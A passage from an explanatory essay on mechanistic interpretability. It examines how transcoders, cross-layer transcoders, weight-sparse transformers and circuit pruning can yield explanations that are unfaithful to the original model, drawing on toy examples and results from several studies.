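to the output, where s and b are numbers set by training. With s = 1 and b = 2, for example, this latent is silent unless the first three entries add up to more than 2. At p they add up to 3, so its activation is 1 and it outputs p, which is the right answer. The transcoder's latents for the three separate entries shifted so that they no longer fire on p.

The original layer treats p like any other input. The table compares the two near p, assuming that no other latent fires there.

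| First three inputs | Original layer | Memorising latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 |

Each output of the original depends on one input, but each of the transcoder's three outputs depends on all three inputs. Intervening on any input reveals the difference.

Olah gives two necessary conditions for such a latent when the original hasn't memorised the point itself:

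- The transcoder's training data must repeat the point.
- The training objective must reward sparse activations.

Across many settings, the product of the two determined whether the latent appeared. The cost of the alternatives suggests why. With directions of length one and an ordinary L1 penalty, three separate latents at strength 1 cost 3λ on p, while one latent along p costs √3λ, or about 1.73λ. If p makes up a share f of the data, memorising it saves about 1.27fλ per training example, which is proportional to both the repetition and the penalty. (Olah used a variant of L1 that is closer to L0, for which the saving is larger still.)

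### Matching derivatives as well as outputs

The memorising latent gives the right output at p but the wrong derivatives. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. At p, the relevant part of the original's Jacobian is a 3 × 3 identity matrix. With the memorising latent above, all nine entries are 1, so six of them are wrong. Olah therefore adds a penalty on the difference:

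‖J_MLP − J_T‖²

Whole Jacobians would take far too much computation for a real layer, so Olah multiplies both by a random vector v and penalises ‖J_MLP v − J_T v‖². Averaged over v, this equals the squared difference between the full Jacobians, up to a constant.

In the toy model this removed the memorising latent, although the latents for the three entries stayed slightly rotated. Olah describes the results as very preliminary and names two problems. First, a transcoder can improve the match artificially by using latents with large weights and strongly negative biases, which change the derivatives but are rarely active enough to incur much L1 penalty. Second, a perfect match may not be desirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian will contain one large component for the active feature and perhaps nine small ones for the others. The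 small components are interference, and a transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would reproduce them.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured how closely the Jacobians of real transcoders match those of the original MLPs. Their score is the cosine similarity between the two matrices, treated as lists of numbers. Olah's memorising latent would score 0.58 at p. A public transcoder for Google's Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3 in a late layer, and nearly all of that came from latents that each copy a single neuron of the original MLP. The other latents on their own scored about 0.05.

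Interference could explain part of the low score, but the latents that don't copy neurons also did badly on a test of consistency across training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seed. When each transcoder had a million latents, only about 22,000 of them had a close match in the other run, and nearly half of those copied neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried keeping only the most active neurons of the original MLP and correcting the result with a trained linear map. This reconstructed the layer's output worse than transcoders did, but kept the model's final predictions closer to the original's. So some of what a transcoder learns in order to reconstruct a layer seems to matter little for the model's predictions. They tested derivatives and predictions, but did not systematically test whether larger interventions have the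 same effects in the transcoder and the original.

### Latents that write to many layers

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. It has a separate decoder direction for each layer it writes to. Training minimises

Σ (reconstruction error at each layer) + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W_i‖ · a_i)

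Here a_i is the activation of latent i, and W_i is the concatenation of all its decoder directions into one vector. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty on a strongly active latent is nearly constant, as with an L0 penalty.

The cross-layer design suits a concept that a model strengthens over several layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven latents that all stood for Copenhagen, and the cross-layer version reduced them to latents in layer 1. In the graphs for a single capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones. Shorter paths are easier to read, but a real intermediate step can disappear along with the repetitions. In the Copenhagen example, the ordinary transcoders also had Copenhagen and Denmark latents that reinforced each other,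 but the cross-layer graph lacked this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the interaction exists in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to that model.

### A circuit with its middle step missing

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested this on a network whose steps they had set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR means that exactly one of the pair is +1. The first layer has four neurons:

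e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f equals 1 and the other is 0. If they are the same, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer then computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which is 1 when both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly for all 16 inputs without ever activating a second-layer latent. Eight first-layer latents formed a lookup table. Four of them activated on the four inputs for which the answer is true, and output the intermediate values and the final answer at once. Ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, also reconstructed both layers perfectly, but their second-layer latents took e, f, g and h as inputs, as the original neuron does.

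We can distinguish the two accounts by setting whichever of e and f is active to zero on an input whose answer is 1. In the original, the sum in the second layer falls from 2 to 1, so the answer changes to 0. In the cross-layer transcoder, the latents that write the answer read only a, b, c and d, so the answer stays at 1.

### Why extra decoders cost so little

Once a first-layer latent is active, giving it a second decoder direction adds less to the penalty than activating another latent in the next layer. The table gives the penalty in units of λ, assuming every activation and decoder direction has size 1, and c = 1 for the tanh versions.

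| Penalty | Two latents with one decoder each | One latent with two decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder length × activation | 2 | 1.41 |
| Tanh of that product | 1.52 | 0.89 |
| Number of active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Tanh, with decoder lengths added separately | 1.52 | 0.96 |

The first row gives √2 for one latent because the length of a vector made of equal perpendicular parts grows with the square root of the number of parts. A latent that writes to nine layers would have a penalty of 3 instead of 9. TopK counts only active latents, so extra decoders don't add to the count.

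An AND of ten such pairs takes 21 neurons in two layers, while the shortcut, a lookup table, needs a latent for each of the 1,024 combinations that make it true. But the penalty applies only to the latents active on a given input, and a lookup table needs only one active at a time. The size of the dictionary does limit this kind of shortcut, and Lange and colleagues accept that the shortcut may be impossible for more complex computations.

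### Evidence from language models

If cross-layer transcoders move computation into early layers, more of their latents should be active there. Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and found that layer 0 often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Ordinary transcoders trained in the same way had roughly equal numbers in every layer, so GPT-2's activations probably don't cause the imbalance.

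*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check on Qwen3-8B. Training divided 360 active latents per token among 36 layers, an average of ten each. Layer 3 received 13.8, although its output is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received 0.9, which fits the predicted shift. But layer 16, in the middle of the network where reconstruction is hardest, received the most, 14.4. Early latents therefore seem to do some of the work of later ones in this model, but far from all of it.

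Lange and colleagues also compared two public sets of transcoders for Gemma-2-2b, one cross-layer and one ordinary, on several dozen prompts. In the cross-layer graphs, nearly all the contributions to the top prediction came from layers 0 and 1. With ordinary transcoders, the contributions built up steadily over all the layers. Different teams trained the two sets, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference.

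The disagreement was clearest for the MIT software licence, in which "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The cross-layer graph suggested that Gemma simply looks up a memorised text. The ordinary transcoders also had latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which responded to 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and to none of 20 controls. Weakening these latents changed Gemma's prediction from "sell" to "selling" in the real licence, and shifted its predictions towards similar forms, such as "publishing" and "printing", in an invented one. This is good evidence that the latents' directions affect the verb form in Gemma itself. It doesn't prove that the rest of the ordinary transcoders' graph is right, and Lange and colleagues concede that ordinary transcoders might have added steps that Gemma doesn't take.

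A licence copied into thousands of files is also the kind of repeated data that produced Olah's memorising latent, so a transcoder may memorise such a licence even where the model applies a general rule.

### Objections to the cross-layer result

One critic asked for inputs on which the toy transcoder's output differs from the original's, such as values between −1 and 1, arguing that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions. Lange and colleagues agreed that this test would be useful but didn't think it defined faithfulness. Two networks could multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication, so their outputs would always match even though their methods differ. Matching outputs are enough for someone who only needs to predict them, but anyone who plans to edit an intermediate step needs the steps to match too, because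 editing e changes the original's answer but not the transcoder's.

Another critic pointed out that a single layer can compute the whole Boolean function, and that the licence example might involve just one missing latent. Lange and colleagues replied that the network they built uses two steps, even if other networks could use one. Their case is stronger for the Boolean function than for the licence example, because a single example can't show how often cross-layer transcoders omit such latents.

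Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the separate lengths of a latent's decoder directions, so that writing to nine layers would count as 9 instead of 3. Hansen tried this on Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how the active latents were distributed over the layers. A possible reason, shown in the last row of the table, is that tanh levels off, so one latent with two decoders is still penalized much less than two latents. Another suggestion is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, which would block long shortcuts but not short ones.

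Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by intervening on the original model. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent. They also compared the overall pattern of changes after an intervention in the original model and in the replacement. The two patterns had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the errors grew considerably over further layers. A single link in such a graph is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but predictions about effects in more distant layers should be tested separately.

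### Transcoders are not the only route: sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the model itself sparse, so they didn't need a separate replacement. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. They trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens.

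To find the circuit for a task, they give each node (such as a neuron or an attention channel) a switch and search for the settings that minimise

task loss + κ × number of nodes kept

where κ sets the price of a node. They freeze every deleted node at its average activation over the training text. Researchers call such a replacement ablation. At the usual target loss of 0.15, the typical probability of the correct token is about 86%.

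Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits with the same task loss in dense models that predicted code equally well. One circuit uses 12 nodes and 9 connections to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value. Deleting only the circuits made the models much worse at the tasks.

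The best evidence comes from a circuit that determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. If the full model works this way, it should close a long nested list with only one bracket, and extra opening brackets in a comment should make it close a flat list with two. The full, unpruned model made both errors. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists.

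Like the sparse attention models that Draye and colleagues trained, a weight-sparse transformer is a new model, not an explanation of an existing one. It also takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an equally capable dense model. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to connect the two by training a sparse model with maps that translate between its activations and a dense model's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. This supports a link between the two models for that signal, but not for the whole circuit.

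### Pruning can create behaviour the model lacks

Drori (2026) replicated the method on small models trained on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, Drori found smaller circuits in the sparse models, and these circuits looked interpretable. On the third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later used two of Drori's models, among others, and reports that many single non-zero weights in sparse models have their own explanation.

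Drori then asked whether pruning would also find a circuit for a task the model doesn't do. In the normal task, the model reads a sentence beginning with "when" and a name, and continues with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was correct on this version more than 95% of the time. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so pruning does find circuits for real behaviour more easily. But 30 nodes is still a small circuit, and its size and accuracy alone give no reason to reject it.

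Deleting nodes can produce new behaviour because the effects of different nodes often cancel out. Suppose that after a male name, one node adds 2 to the score for "is" and another subtracts 2. In the full model these cancel, but deleting the second node raises the score for "is" by 2. Even a network with only 1,000 nodes can be pruned in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, and the pruning method searches for ones that give the desired answer.

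Some circuits for real tasks also worked differently from the full model. In the pronoun task, one attention head in the full model attended from the last token to the name. In the pruned version, it attended equally to every token and still worked because the remaining nodes responded strongly only to names. Another node's activation was positive for male names in the full model, but after pruning it was negative for female names. An explanation based on the pruned activations would misdescribe what that node does in the full model.

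### A circuit that follows the wrong name

Drori's clearest test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him", meaning Leo. Every sentence used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite gender from the second. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender.

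| Names | Correct | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo, Mia | him | him | him |
| Leo, Peter | him | him | her |

The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on mixed pairs and 0.81 on same-gender pairs, so it can't have relied mainly on the second name. Drori pruned the model 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender pairs.

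The second name is a proxy in the same sense as the spare thermometer. The two names' genders predicted each other perfectly in the pruning data, so the rules could not be distinguished by loss or node count. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls it circuit non-uniqueness when two different circuits both preserve a model's performance on a task. Adding same-gender sentences to the pruning data would remove this ambiguity, but only because Drori knew which two rules to separate. It would not prevent the nonsense circuit.

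### Making the search harder to exploit

Because layer normalisation rescales a token's vector to a standard size, pruning can make a circuit more confident in the correct answer while removing most of the evidence for it. Suppose a vector has length 10, and ten nodes each contribute 0.1 to it in the direction of the correct answer. After rescaling to length one, the correct direction has strength 0.1. If pruning keeps one of the ten nodes and shrinks the whole vector to length 0.5, the strength after rescaling is 0.2.

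Drori blocked this by using the full model's scaling factors in the pruned one. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Circuits from a larger model also did better on same-gender sentences, but those from a smaller model did worse. Drori tuned the pruning settings only once for each model and task, so luck in the tuning may explain the difference. In any case, using the full model's scaling factors doesn't reliably make pruning find the right circuit.

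The values that replace deleted nodes also matter. Drori set them to zero because this gave smaller circuits than the averages that Gao and colleagues used, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes. The failures may therefore be less common with the original procedure. Gao and colleagues accept that averages are an imperfect test, but argue that unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help. That is plausible for deletions chosen at random, but a search can find the rare ones that help, as it did in the nonsense task.

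*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) instead uses activation patching, as Draye and colleagues did, and takes the replacement values from a slightly altered prompt. This keeps the values realistic, but Gao and colleagues found that it can miss essential steps. If both prompts use the same variable name, for example, swapping activations between them won't reveal the nodes that copy the name.

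In response to Drori, a researcher who works on splitting networks' weights into simpler components proposed deleting a random subset of the nodes outside the circuit, or letting an adversary choose the worst subset, instead of deleting them all. In the cancelling example, a circuit that keeps only the node adding 2 works when the other node is absent and fails when it is present. Random deletion would reveal the failure about half the time, and an adversary would reveal it every time. Random deletion protects against circuits that work only when the other nodes are absent, much as ContextCite's coin flips protected against correlated sentences.

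An adversary with too much freedom could also break a correct circuit by fitting the deletions to random noise in each input. Under the proposal, the adversary must therefore choose one set of deletions for a whole batch of inputs. Nobody has yet reported whether sparse models keep their sixteenfold advantage under such a test, so the comparison by Gao and colleagues has been shown to hold only for the kind of pruning they used. The bracket predictions don't depend on the pruning method, because they were tested on the full model.

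### How far the lasso explains these failures

The memorising latent and the cross-layer shortcut incur a small sparsity penalty for the same reason that the lasso selects a composite direction over the separate directions it combines. A vector made of perpendicular parts is shorter than the sum of the parts' lengths. Pruning has no composite to select, but it also penalises every part it keeps, so it favours a smaller set that gives the right answers on the available data over the set the model uses.

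The lasso can select a composite only if the analyst has already included it among the variables. A transcoder learns its own composites during training, which is why the repeated data mattered in Olah's example. The regression also has no sequence of steps, so if x₃ replaces x₁ and x₂, the list of variables is wrong, but no intermediate result like e is lost.

Pruning is even less like the lasso, because deleting a node changes the activations of the nodes that take input from it, whereas dropping a variable from a regression leaves the values of the others unchanged. The search therefore alters the quantities it is selecting from. As with rationales, there is no fixed covariance matrix to which the irrepresentable condition could apply. Even if the full model's activations had satisfied the condition, a node could still have changed its meaning after pruning.
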